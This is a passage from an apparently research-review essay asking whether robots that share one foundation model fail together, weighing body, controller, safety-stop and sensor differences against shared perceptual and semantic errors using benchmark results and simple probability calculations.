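Real images vary in many ways besides angle, including lighting, distance, blur and background. A failure region can be narrow in one of these respects and wide in another. If a model misses glass because it is transparent, changing the camera's angle may not help, but a lamp that puts a reflection on the edge might. Two robots avoid sharing an error only if their images differ in a way for which the failure region is narrow.

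Diversity can therefore keep robots from failing together when the model's failure region is narrow, but mostly not when it is wide. The sceptic's second premise, that robots with different sensors do not misperceive alike, holds for only some of a model's errors. To know which kind of error matters more, researchers have to measure how wide the model's failure regions are compared with the differences between real robots.

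### How learned models differ from ordinary programs

The comparison with ordinary programs has limits, because a learned model's failure regions may have much more ragged boundaries. Ammann and Knight found no correct answers inside the failure regions they mapped, at the resolution they used. Ghanem cites a study in which GPT-4 judged whether pieces of code were vulnerable. Trivial renaming changed its answer about one time in six, and adding unrelated library functions did so about one time in four. GPT-4 is an old model and the task involved text, but if a robot model reacts to images in this way, its failure regions have no clear width. A tiny change in camera position could then prevent one robot's failure and cause another's. That would favour the sceptic, because two robots could get different results from almost the same view.

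Moving a camera also changes more than moving a radar point does. Ammann and Knight chose changes that should leave the correct answer acceptable, but a different camera position may reveal an edge or hide it behind a cup. The second robot can succeed because it has better information, even if the model still has the same weakness, or it can fail for a new reason.

Another difference is that an ordinary fault has a specific location in the code. Knight and Leveson could correct each fault and switch the correction on and off, so researchers could find out exactly which failures each fault caused. A learned model's behavior depends on a great many parameters, so there is usually no single line to correct. If a model misses glass shelves in a hundred test images, those failures may come from one wide region of inputs or from many narrow ones, and researchers can't tell which from the number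 of failures alone.

Some of a learned model's errors may also depend little on the details of the image. If the model does not treat a knife near a toddler as dangerous, moving the camera by 10 degrees, or even 90, may only give it another clear view of the knife and the child. In the camera example, w would then be larger than any difference in mounting.

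## Errors of movement: what different bodies and controllers change

A shared model with a wide failure region may give two robots the same wrong command. Whether both then hurt someone depends on how each robot's controller and body carry out the command, which is where the sceptic's first premise applies. Different bodies could keep failures separate in two ways. First, each body has its own failures, such as a worn pad that slips, and these have no shared cause. Second, a body and its controller can change what happens after the model makes a mistake, so that one robot injures a worker and another stops.

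### One command on two arms

Suppose a model sends two robot arms the same command to move the hand ten centimetres forward and close the fingers on a cup. Each robot's software must calculate joint angles that put the hand there, which is called inverse kinematics. A long arm may have several solutions, but a short arm near full stretch may have none, so it stops early or reaches the spot at an awkward angle. Domae and colleagues note that a hand path recorded on one robot can cause a collision or put the goal out of reach when used on an arm of a different length.

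Calibration adds its own error because the robot has to convert a position in the camera image into a position for its hand. If someone has knocked the camera by one degree since the last calibration, a cup 60 cm away appears about a centimetre from where it really is. The other robot may not share this error, because its camera may still be straight.

The arms may also follow the same plan at different speeds. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model of the same name from the company Physical Intelligence. The model planned 50 steps at a time and replaced each plan after 15 or 25 steps. Most of the company's robots take 50 steps a second, but its UR5e industrial arms take 20. The faster robots therefore get a new plan every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and the UR5e arms every 0.75 to 1.25 seconds. If the cup starts to tip just after a new plan begins, the UR5e reacts later. The UR5e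 is also much heavier than the company's other arms, so it takes more force to stop.

Small differences have larger effects when a robot touches something. An arm that pushes into a surface presses with a force of approximately F = k × x, where k is the arm's stiffness and x is how far past the surface the command would take the hand. If the command is 5 mm too deep, an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre presses with 5 newtons, roughly the weight of a full half-litre bottle. An arm twenty times as stiff presses with 100 newtons, which may crack a cup that the first arm would only nudge. The fingers matter too, since a soft pad can grip a cup that would slide against a hard one.

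A humanoid must also stay upright. *CLIFT* (2026) adapts Google's on-device robot model to the Unitree G1 humanoid. The model sends target angles for the arms and hands, a walking speed and a direction for the body to face. A separate controller turns these into commands for every joint and keeps the robot balanced. If two humanoids with different balance controllers received the same instruction to lean towards a shelf, perhaps only one would fall.

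This evidence supports the first premise more strongly for robots of different makes than for two robots of the same make, which have the same arm lengths and control rate and usually the same controller software. Robots of the same make still differ in wear and calibration. But the balance controller in *CLIFT* is itself a trained model, so every G1 that runs a copy of it has the same weaknesses in balance.

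### The work left on each new robot

Domae and colleagues count a problem as part of the embodiment gap only if it arises from moving a model, a representation or data to another body, so new lighting around the same robot doesn't count. They map 21 methods, or groups of related methods, on two axes. On the horizontal axis, they rank what robots can share by how far it is from physical execution. The vertical axis has four stages, which show where the main work remains on a new robot.

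| Work left on the new robot | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Connecting the plan to skills the robot has | The plan is sound, but the robot lacks a skill it needs |
| Calibrating the robot and matching the model's commands to its controls | The same command moves the hand too far or too fast |
| Making contact and controlling force | The object slips, a part goes in only partway, or the robot presses too hard |
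| Stopping safely and recovering | The robot doesn't stop after a failure, or can't resume |

Methods that share something closer to physical movement tend to leave work at a later stage, though the pattern is loose. Three researchers independently classified each method by what it shares and where work remains. All three agreed on what was shared in 16 of the 21 cases, but on where work remained in only 10. Most disagreements were about whether a method's main unfinished work was calibration or contact.

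Domae and colleagues put none of the 21 entries in the row for safety and recovery. The empty row doesn't mean these problems are solved. They conclude that safe stopping and recovery have not yet become a central target of research on robot foundation models. Their sorting may exaggerate the gap a little, because each method gets only one place on the map, even if it has unfinished work on both calibration and safety. But a second check supports the same conclusion. They searched nine groups of methods for the details a reader would need to judge a transfer to a new robot. For seven, they could not find how often people had intervened, or how often the robot had stopped or needed to recover.

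The survey gives good reason to expect local failures. Engineers have to calibrate each type of robot, match its controls and tune its contact forces, and a mistake in that work affects only the robots it was done for. However, they do most of this work before a robot starts its job. If a model can't grip a cup with a new arm, it fails in the workshop and the customer never sees the failure. Independence depends on the mixture of errors that remains after this work, which the survey doesn't measure.

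### When a stop turns an accident into a halt

The same perceptual error can cause different amounts of harm in different workplaces. Suppose a model mistakes a worker's forearm for part of a bench and directs a robot arm to put a box there. In one factory, the controller limits how hard the arm can press, so the arm bumps the worker and stops, leaving a bruise at most. In a second, a scanner has already stopped the arm because the worker came too close. In a third, the installer assumed that nobody would enter the area, and a heavy arm brings the box down at full force, seriously injuring the worker.

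Safety engineers call the first protection "power and force limiting" and the second "speed and separation monitoring." The February 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, includes both. According to Autonomous Intelligence's *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer*, a blog post on robot certification, the revision moved most of an earlier specification on these methods into the standard's second part. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot" and treated collaboration as a property of the application.

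The change matters because an arm that is safe with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a blade. Two companies can buy the same arm and model but end up with different speeds, force limits and fences because their tools and layouts differ. This is probably the best version of the first premise, since the differences come from people thinking about what could go wrong at each site. This argument doesn't apply to home kitchens, which industrial standards don't cover.

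To estimate how much local stops could help, suppose the same dangerous command reaches two robots on one day in 1,000 and, without a stop, always hurts someone.

| | Chance that one given robot hurts someone | Chance that both do on the same day | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Separate stops that each work 90% of the time | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
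| Stops that work 90% of the time but always fail together | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

If the robots' stops fail independently, harm from each robot falls to a tenth and joint harm to a hundredth, even though the robots still fully share the model's error. If the stops fail together, each person near a robot is as well protected as with independent stops, but the correlation between harms from different robots doesn't fall.

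Robots could fail to stop in the same situations if the shared model decides when they stop. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google's new reasoning model is better at detecting people nearby and can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone gets too close. A model that fails to recognise a crouching person might move the arm towards that person and also fail to trigger a stop. Google DeepMind warns that the similar feature in its robot models "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, a summary of a model's uses and limits, for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends adding low-level controllers and hardware-specific safety mechanisms.

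Force limits and scanners don't catch a wrong action that the robot performs gently, such as pouring bleach into a bucket that already holds acid. To test whether π0.7 would follow an instruction that went against its training data, Ai and colleagues told it to put the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the bin for dirty dishes. It did much better than the company's earlier models. A controller can't distinguish the movements of throwing away a plate from those of tidying up. For errors like these, the separate stops in the table would work 0% of the time, and the correlation would go back to 1.

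Stopping can also cause harm. An arm on a bench can usually hold still when a fault appears, but a standing humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on someone. And if one trigger halts a thousand robots at once, a hospital that relies on them to carry medicine loses them all together, even if no one is struck.

### How far one checkpoint carries over

The embodiment gap shrinks when a model works on a new body with little extra training. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an unusually small model of 52 million parameters. The model takes a camera image and, instead of a written instruction, a point in space where the fingers should touch the object, door or drawer. People supplied 23 hours of demonstrations using a handheld gripper with an iPhone attached.

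The researchers put the same kind of gripper and phone on four robots and ran the same checkpoint of the picking model on all of them. They changed only the mounting and the software that converts hand positions into joint angles. The table shows how often each robot picked up an unfamiliar object on the first try, with the researchers' margins of error.

| Robot | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
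| Hello Robot Stretch 3 | 250 | 83.2% ± 7.9 |
| Franka FR3 | 100 | 79.0% ± 10.9 |
| xArm 6 | 100 | 83.0% ± 17.9 |
| Universal Robots UR3e | 100 | 70.0% ± 15.2 |

Cui and colleagues attribute the UR3e's lower success rate to its short forward reach. The UR3e failed in 30 of every 100 trials, 13 more than the xArm. If reach explains that whole gap, then the UR3e's body caused 13 of the 30 failures, and the other 17 have some cause that the xArm might share. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could also explain part of the gap. The Stretch's figure is harder to compare because that robot was tested on 25 objects in five rooms, while the others were each tested on ten objects at a fixed workstation.

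The experiment also left out many of the differences between bodies, since all four robots had the same fingers, pads and camera, with the camera in the same place relative to the hand. It shows that the part of the robot above the wrist matters fairly little for picking up small objects, but it didn't test what happens when one robot has two hard fingers and another has five soft ones.

The π0.7 experiments changed more of the body. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its laundry-folding data on small, light arms and none on its pair of UR5e arms, though it had trained the model on other tasks with that pair. The model folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. They had an average of 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely but had never folded a shirt with this pair.

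How the model did this complicates the first premise. On the small arms, operators had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, the model gripped from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. In another task, operators had put a shirt in a bag by holding the bag open with one small arm and inserting the shirt with the other. The model did the whole task with one UR5e arm.

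The model now gives each body a command that fits it, rather than one command that affects the two bodies differently. This removes many of the failures that used to be local, because the model does part of the adjustment that engineers once did for each robot. But it may also create some useful diversity. A grip from above and a tilted grip could fail on different shirts, much as programs written by different methods can fail on different inputs. Ai and colleagues didn't test for this. They found that folding on the UR5e improved when a second model drew a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, but a wrong picture could cause both grips to fail at once.

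Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90% on tasks the model has trained for, but drop to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. They add that, with so much training data, they can't always tell whether a task is really new.

Google has used one model with a wider variety of hands. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, which gives figures from Google's own charts, one checkpoint ran both the Apollo 2 humanoid, with two types of hand, and a two-armed Franka robot with grippers. Nobody outside Google has checked the results.

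| Body | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Closing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with a Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
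| | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

The table shows how much the task matters, but not which body is better, because each body did different tasks. The same hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a bulb and 36% of the time at screwing one in, perhaps because screwing in requires lining up the threads. That 56-point gap on one body is much larger than the 13-point gap between the best and worst arms in the experiment by Cui and colleagues. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if the task decides most of the outcome, two different robots with the same job will have trouble with much the same things.

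The success of Google's smaller on-device model still depends heavily on the robot's body. On robots introduced only in the last stage of training, its success rate rose with more data for each task, from 6.7% to 53.3% on the SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on the Dexmate. The previous version reached only 6.7% and 33.3%. Judging by the new version's figures, bodies are still an important source of failure, but less so than before.

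### Better bodies, more correlated failures

As local failures become rarer, the remaining failures may be more correlated. Suppose a mistake in the shared model makes both robots fail on 5% of matched trials, where both robots face the same task in the same scene. Suppose each body also causes its own failure on 15% of trials, independently of the other. Each robot then fails 19.3% of the time, both fail 7.1% of the time, and the correlation between their failures is 0.22. An engineer who studied these robots would see mostly slipped grips and missed positions, and could reasonably call the failures local.

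If better hands and controllers cut each body's own failures from 15% to 1%, each robot would fail only 6% of the time. But both would still fail together 5% of the time, and the correlation between their failures would rise to 0.83. The shared model would make no more mistakes than before, but those mistakes would now cause most of each robot's failures.

This is the opposing argument as a calculation, and it assumes that the model's 5% is shared across bodies. If each body led the model to make different mistakes, the correlation would stay low however good the hands became.

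Cui and colleagues give a small example of shared software causing most of the failures that retrying did not fix. They added a verifier, a general-purpose vision-language model that checked the scene after each attempt and judged whether the robot had succeeded. If it judged that the robot had failed, the robot tried again, up to ten times. On the Stretch, the only robot they tested this on, success rose from 83% to 90% for picking up objects, from 81% to 91% for opening doors and drawers, and from 96% to 98% for closing them. The vast majority of the remaining failures occurred because the verifier had classified a failed attempt as a success.

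The figures give a rough idea of how often that happened. With touch points chosen by a model, as in the retries, a single attempt to pick something up failed 19% of the time. If v is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepted, and each retry was as hard as the first attempt, then

final failure rate = 0.19v / (1 − 0.19(1 − v)).

The final failure rate was 9.6%. If the verifier wrongly accepted every remaining failure, v is about 0.45, meaning it accepted nearly half of the failed attempts it checked. With a perfect verifier and retries no harder than the first attempt, almost no failures would have remained.

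A wrong verdict from the verifier can also lead to a collision. The Stretch successfully fetched a bag of coffee beans from a cabinet in six of ten runs. In most of the failed runs, the robot opened the door only partway, the verifier accepted this, and the robot then hit the door as it reached for the bag. A correct judgement about the door would have prevented these collisions, though an accident report might list them as errors of movement.

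The verifier was GPT-4o, which is now old, and newer models may do much better. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a check that uses video rather than still pictures to catch failures as they happen. But one general-purpose model still checks the work of many robot bodies, and robot makers whose movement models have nothing in common could all use the same verifier.

Even so, robots that share a verifier need not fail on the same day. The verifier's mistake does harm only after a robot has failed at something, and failures such as slipped grips happen at different times on different robots. Accidents will cluster only if many robots encounter the same trigger, such as a new type of cabinet door that sticks halfway.

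### Why success rates don't show whether robots fail together

Cui and colleagues, Ai and colleagues, and Google all report a separate success rate for each robot. Similar rates on different bodies don't show that the bodies fail in the same way. If two robots each succeed in 80 of 100 matched trials, for example, their failures could follow any of three very different patterns.

| | Both succeed | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | Both fail | Correlation |
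|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fail together | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Independent | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Always fail together | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

If two robots try to grip each of ten objects ten times, they could always fail together, never fail together, or fail independently. They always fail together if two of the objects are too slippery for either robot and the other eight are easy. They never fail together if one robot can't hold the two heaviest objects, the other can't hold the two thinnest, and both can hold the rest. Their failures are independent if every object is equally hard and grips slip at random.

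Success rates do limit how often two robots can fail together. In the experiment by Cui and colleagues, the Franka failed 21% of the time and the UR3e 30%. In matched trials at those rates, the UR3e would fail while the Franka succeeded at least 9% of the time. Both could fail together on anything from 0% to 21% of trials, compared with 6.3% if their failures were independent. The correlation could be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.79, which is too wide a range to show whether the failures are independent.

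A small matched experiment could test whether different arms tend to fail on the same trials. Researchers could mark positions on a table, put the same objects there in the same order and run the same checkpoint on each arm. If two arms each succeeded 80% of the time and failed independently, researchers would expect both to fail in 4 of 100 trials. With a correlation of 0.5, they would expect about 12 joint failures, and independent arms would produce 12 or more less than once in 1,000 experiments. Cui and colleagues already ran 100 trials on each of three arms, but they randomised where the objects lay, so trials on one arm can't be matched exactly with trials on another.

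It would also help to run each arm through the same trials twice, because small differences in motion and in the model's output keep any robot from repeating its own failures exactly. If one arm failed both times on 12% of trials, and two different arms failed together on 11%, changing the body would have prevented almost none of the shared failures. If the two different arms failed together on only 5%, changing the body would have prevented most of them.

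Researchers would then need to record why each joint failure happened. Domae and colleagues suggest four groups of causes: misunderstanding the instruction or scene, a mismatch between the model's commands and the robot's controls, a movement that the new body can't reproduce, and failure in physical execution. Joint failures in the last three groups would count against the first premise, because different bodies ought to keep those errors independent. Joint failures in the first group would be more relevant to the second premise, at least if the robots had different cameras. The four arms that Cui and colleagues tested didn't meet that condition, because they all carried the same kind of phone.

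## Errors of seeing: whether different sensors help

The sceptic's second premise, that robots with different sensors do not misperceive alike, is plausible for some perceptual errors and much weaker for others.

A view-dependent error occurs only from certain camera positions, in certain light or through certain lenses. For example, a model may place the edge of a shelf correctly from a mast camera but three centimetres too near from a wrist camera. A view-independent error comes from something the model has never learned to interpret. A model that doesn't understand reflections may reach for a reflected cup from any position where the reflection is visible. Two robots with different cameras will often not share the shelf error, but they will probably both reach for the reflected cup. View-independent errors are therefore more useful to anyone trying to mislead many robots.

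### Moving only the camera

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much robot models depend on a familiar view. They tested ten openly available models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and changed one condition at a time. To change the viewpoint, they moved the scene camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. In a separate test, they left the camera alone and started the arm in a different pose. The table shows success rates for six of the models.

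| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Starting pose changed | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% |

Across all ten models, moving the camera cut success by an average of 62 percentage points, and changing the starting pose cut it by 60.

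After the scene camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on about 60% of tasks, compared with 17% for the version without a wrist camera. The benchmark never moves the wrist camera, so a model can rely on a view that hasn't changed. For this reason, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) blanks out the wrist image in both training and testing. Robots from different makers usually differ in both cameras, so their views may differ more than the benchmark's do.

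### Fragile vision keeps failures apart

This fragility supports doubts that robots sharing a model will have strongly correlated failures. If two robots ran OpenVLA-OFT on the same tasks, the one with its camera positioned as in the training data would fail 2.9% of the time, and the one with a moved camera would fail 40.3% of the time. Even if the second robot failed every time the first did, it would fail alone on at least 37 of every 100 tasks, and the correlation between their failures could not exceed about 0.21.

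A second robot that fails because its camera is badly placed would be too unreliable for anyone to want. Few customers would ever receive one, because a badly placed camera, like an unsuitable arm, causes failures in the workshop, where engineers can correct them. The differences that remain in service are smaller, such as a knocked camera, a dirty lens or low sun through a window. These vary between robots, but they do less to keep failures independent than the benchmark's large shifts would suggest.

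The model's sensitivity to camera position also stops helping when neither robot's camera suits the model. Two robots running π0 with moved cameras would each fail on 84% of tasks, so both would fail on at least 68% of them.

Newer models handle some changes better, but results for camera changes are uneven. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 96.2% success after a change of starting pose but only 60.9% after a change of camera, compared with about 76% for the best competing model. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) with no extra training for the benchmark succeeded 94.9% of the time under changed lighting and 65.7% with a moved camera. The success rate of a model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fell to 9.8% when the camera was moved.

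Training on varied conditions can remove much of the problem. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions, and its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. They used the same tools to create the training and test variations, so the gain may be smaller with real cameras. The success rate from unfamiliar starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

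Such training would make the remaining failures more alike, as better hands and controllers would. Suppose the model fails on 2% of tasks whatever the camera view, and all its other failures are independent between two robots with different cameras. Before the extra training, both robots would fail together on about 20% of tasks, and the correlation between their failures would be 0.03. Afterwards, they would fail together on 2.3% of tasks, with a correlation of 0.26. An operator should prefer the result of the training, because the robots would fail together about a ninth as often, even though the correlation is higher.

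### A mirror on the workbench

Mirrors are a good test of errors that don't depend on the camera's viewpoint. A flat mirror makes a cup appear as far behind the glass as the cup is in front of it, and this apparent position is the same from every angle that shows the reflection. Two cameras on opposite sides of a bench would both show a second cup in the same place.

In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Peking University added mirrors to eight simulated tasks, including stacking blocks, folding clothes and putting tubes in a rack. They tested five models of three types. WALL-OSS is a VLA, while VPP2 and Awomo-0.5 are world action models, which predict future camera images as well as movements. Like these three, Rex-M1 Preview came already trained for robots. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, worked as an agent that looked at images and called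 software tools to move the arms.

Each model started from the same layouts in four conditions: no mirror, one upright mirror, two upright mirrors at right angles, and a mirrored tabletop. There were 15 attempts per task in each condition, or five for Astra. The table shows success rates.

| Model | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop | Average drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
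| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10.8 |
| VPP2 | 72.5% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 27.5% | 40.6 |
| WALL-OSS | 67.5% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 46.9 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8% | 15.8% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7% | 15.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% | 56.7 |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the upright tests for WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 with plain matte panels of the same shape. The middle column below shows the success rates implied by their counts of paired failures.

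| | Nothing added | Plain panel | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% |
| WALL-OSS, two | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% |
| Awomo-0.5, one | 60.8% | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| Awomo-0.5, two | 60.8% | 39.2% | 6.7% |

With one mirror, most of the drop would also have happened with a plain panel, either because the panel was in the way or because the scene looked unfamiliar. With two mirrors, reflections mattered more, accounting for roughly a third of the drop for WALL-OSS and 60% for Awomo-0.5.

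Collisions don't explain all of the extra failures. Liu and colleagues picked out the attempts that succeeded both with nothing added and with a plain panel but failed with a mirror. In 50% to 88% of these, depending on the model and the number of mirrors, the robot touched neither the panel nor the mirror.

The mirrored tabletop added no obstacles, so the large drops there came from how the scene looked. Liu and colleagues didn't test an unfamiliar tabletop without reflections, so some of the drop could come from the new surface itself rather than its reflections.

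They describe three kinds of failure: hitting the mirror, reaching for a reflected object, and misjudging where a real object is. The last was especially clear for VPP2. On three tasks chosen for closer study, its success fell from 97.8% on the ordinary tabletop to 4.4% on the mirrored one. In 95.6% of the mirrored attempts, its gripper closed and lifted at some point with no target object between the fingers, which never happened on the ordinary tabletop.

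Mirrors also lowered success rates on real robots. Liu and colleagues tested two other models, π0.5 and FastWAM, on a Franka arm across four tasks, with ten trials per task in each condition. π0.5 succeeded 77.5% of the time without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM's success rates in the same conditions were 60%, 30% and 10%. Each model stacked blocks in eight of ten trials on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one.

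### How far the mirror results reach

These experiments varied the model and the scene but did not vary each model's cameras, so they don't directly test whether two robots with the same model and different cameras would fail together at a mirror. Some indirect evidence suggests they would. All five simulated models received images from a head camera and two wrist cameras that moved with the arms. The models therefore saw the reflections from many angles during each attempt, but four of the five still failed most of the time.

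Mirrors also affected some models much more than others. With one mirror, Awomo-0.5's success rate at folding clothes fell from 86.7% to zero, while WALL-OSS's fell from 86.7% to 66.7%. VPP2's rose from 80% with no mirrors to 100% with two. Robots with different models may therefore avoid some shared failures, even when there are mirrors in the room.

Astra lost far less than the other models, although its figures rest on only 40 attempts per condition. It touched a mirror in 55% of attempts with one mirror and 85% with two, more often than any other model, but it usually recovered. In a separate test, the robot had to push a T-shaped block away from its own reflection. Astra succeeded in all 15 attempts, often by changing its approach after hitting the mirror, while WALL-OSS succeeded in 18 of 45 and VPP2 in 8 of 45. Difficulty with mirrors is therefore not inherent to robot models, and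 a better shared model could remove much of it from every robot at once.

Astra is slow, however. When X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) tested it on another simulated benchmark, each decision took more than 30 seconds. The simulation paused while Astra decided, but objects around a real robot could move in that time.

### Weaknesses that several models share

X Square Robot trained four other models on the same demonstrations and then tested them. The best put a cup on a plate 90% of the time in familiar conditions, but none succeeded in unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar conditions changed the scene, the gripper and the camera settings together. Any of these could have caused the failures, so they may or may not reflect a shared problem with perception. All four models also scored zero at plugging in a charger and at a task with a screw, even in familiar conditions. X Square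 Robot attributes such results mainly to the precise final stage of a task, so they are weak evidence about perception.

A few of the shared weaknesses do involve vision. On a temperature-setting task, the four models succeeded at most 2.5% of the time in unfamiliar conditions. Astra scored 59.5 points higher for partial progress than the best of the four, so this weakness isn't universal either.

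*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines how general-purpose models fail when they control robots through software tools. It sorts the failures of thirteen models into four types. Two concern seeing: misreading what is in the scene, and failing to find the same physical point in images from two cameras. The other two are physically unsuitable plans, such as a grip from an impossible angle, and mistakes in the geometry code that the models write.

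Older Qwen models made basic misreadings in 12% to 24% of trials, such as taking a zero for a nine or an upturned cup for an upright one. Yuan and colleagues found none by GPT-5.6 Sol or Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Matching points between cameras remains hard even for the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The software rejected 31.5% of its attempts because the chosen points didn't match.

This trend may support the sceptic's view. A model that mistakes an upturned cup for an upright one could well do so from several angles, whereas a mismatch of a few pixels depends on the exact pair of images. If so, better models are making fewer of the errors that robots with different cameras would share, at least in simple scenes without mirrors. But Yuan and colleagues measured how often each type of error occurred, and two models that make the same type of error may still make it in different scenes.

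### Depth, lidar and touch

Robots can differ in the types of sensors they carry as well as in where their cameras sit. A depth camera measures the distance to each point in an image, and a lidar measures distances to surrounding objects by timing laser pulses. Touch sensors in the fingers register contact and pressure. If only one of two robots has such a sensor, the extra information might prevent an error that would otherwise affect both.

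Yuan and colleagues tested this for depth by giving the same models the same tasks with and without it. The table shows success rates.

| Model | Colour images only | Colour and depth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.7% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 25.0% | 29.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 24.0% |

Adding depth readings removed only about one in ten of Astra's failures and a smaller share of the other two models'. In a smaller comparison, Astra's score, which includes partial credit, rose by less than one point. Depth helped more where small distances mattered, and Qwen's success rate on precision tasks rose from 2.1% to 18.8%. These readings came from a simulator and were exact, but Yuan and colleagues point out that real readings can fluctuate or go missing even when nothing in the scene moves.

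Knowing the camera's position mattered more than knowing depth. Without depth, the models could still locate an object by finding it in two images and calculating where the lines of sight crossed, but only if they knew where each camera was. When Yuan and colleagues withheld that information too, Astra's score fell from 55.0 to 31.3 and Qwen's from 31.4 to 9.1. Two robots with identical cameras could therefore fail at different times if only one has accurately calibrated cameras.

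As with the different arms, we can't tell from separate success rates whether depth sensing keeps failures independent. Given those rates, a robot running Astra with depth sensing and one running it without could both fail on anywhere from 1% to 48% of matched tasks.

An extra sensor also doesn't help if the model has no input for it. The cameras on the real Franka arm in the mirror tests could measure depth, but Liu and colleagues switched that function off, and both models worked from colour images. Even a model that accepts an extra signal may make little use of it. When Fei and colleagues removed the written instruction, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one set of tasks barely changed, which suggests that the model had been relying on the images. A model trained mostly on colour images could likewise make little use of depth.

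A surface that causes trouble for a camera may do the same for the added sensor. Most of a laser pulse passes through a clear glass shelf, so a lidar can miss the shelf just as a colour camera does. A pulse that reaches a cup via a mirror travels further than it would directly, and the lidar places the cup behind the mirror. Two cameras that see the reflection will give the same wrong position, so comparing their images won't expose the mistake. *When Depth Lies* (Liu et al., 2026) tested vision-language models on colour and depth images of real mirror scenes, and reported that the models had difficulty reconciling the reflections with the depth readings. Smoke can also degrade both camera and lidar data.

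Touch doesn't depend on light, so giving robots different touch sensors should make some errors independent that different depth sensors can't. A robot with sensitive fingers could detect that it had closed them on a reflection and look again, while a robot without them would carry on lifting nothing. But a robot can't use touch to detect a glass door before its arm reaches it, and if it places a cup beyond the edge of a shelf, it may feel nothing unusual until it lets go. The model also has to use the signal. On the real Franka, both models received the gripper's opening width, which is a crude sense of touch because fingers that close on nothing usually close further. Mirrors still caused most of their attempts at some tasks to fail.

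Extra sensors more reliably keep robot failures independent when their signals bypass the shared model, as when a safety scanner stops an arm directly.

None of these experiments measures how often one model fails with two different sensors in the same scene. A simulator could measure this with little effort. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* already renders the same simulated moment from different camera positions to train its model. Researchers could run matched trials, as with the arms, using one checkpoint and two camera positions, and then repeat them on a mirrored table. If the model failed from both positions about as often as expected by chance on the ordinary table, but far more often than that on the mirrored one, the second premise would hold for errors that depend on the view but not for errors caused by reflections.

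## Errors of understanding: misread instructions and missed dangers

Better sensors can't correct semantic errors, because the model has already seen the scene correctly. The opposing argument's main claim is that these errors occur unchanged in every robot body.

### From a misjudgement to an accident

Suppose a user asks a robot to bring a freshly boiled kettle to a table where a toddler is sitting. The robot does harm only if this situation arises, the model misjudges it and the body can complete the act:

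P(harm) = P(situation arises) × P(model misjudges it) × P(body completes the act),

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier steps have happened.

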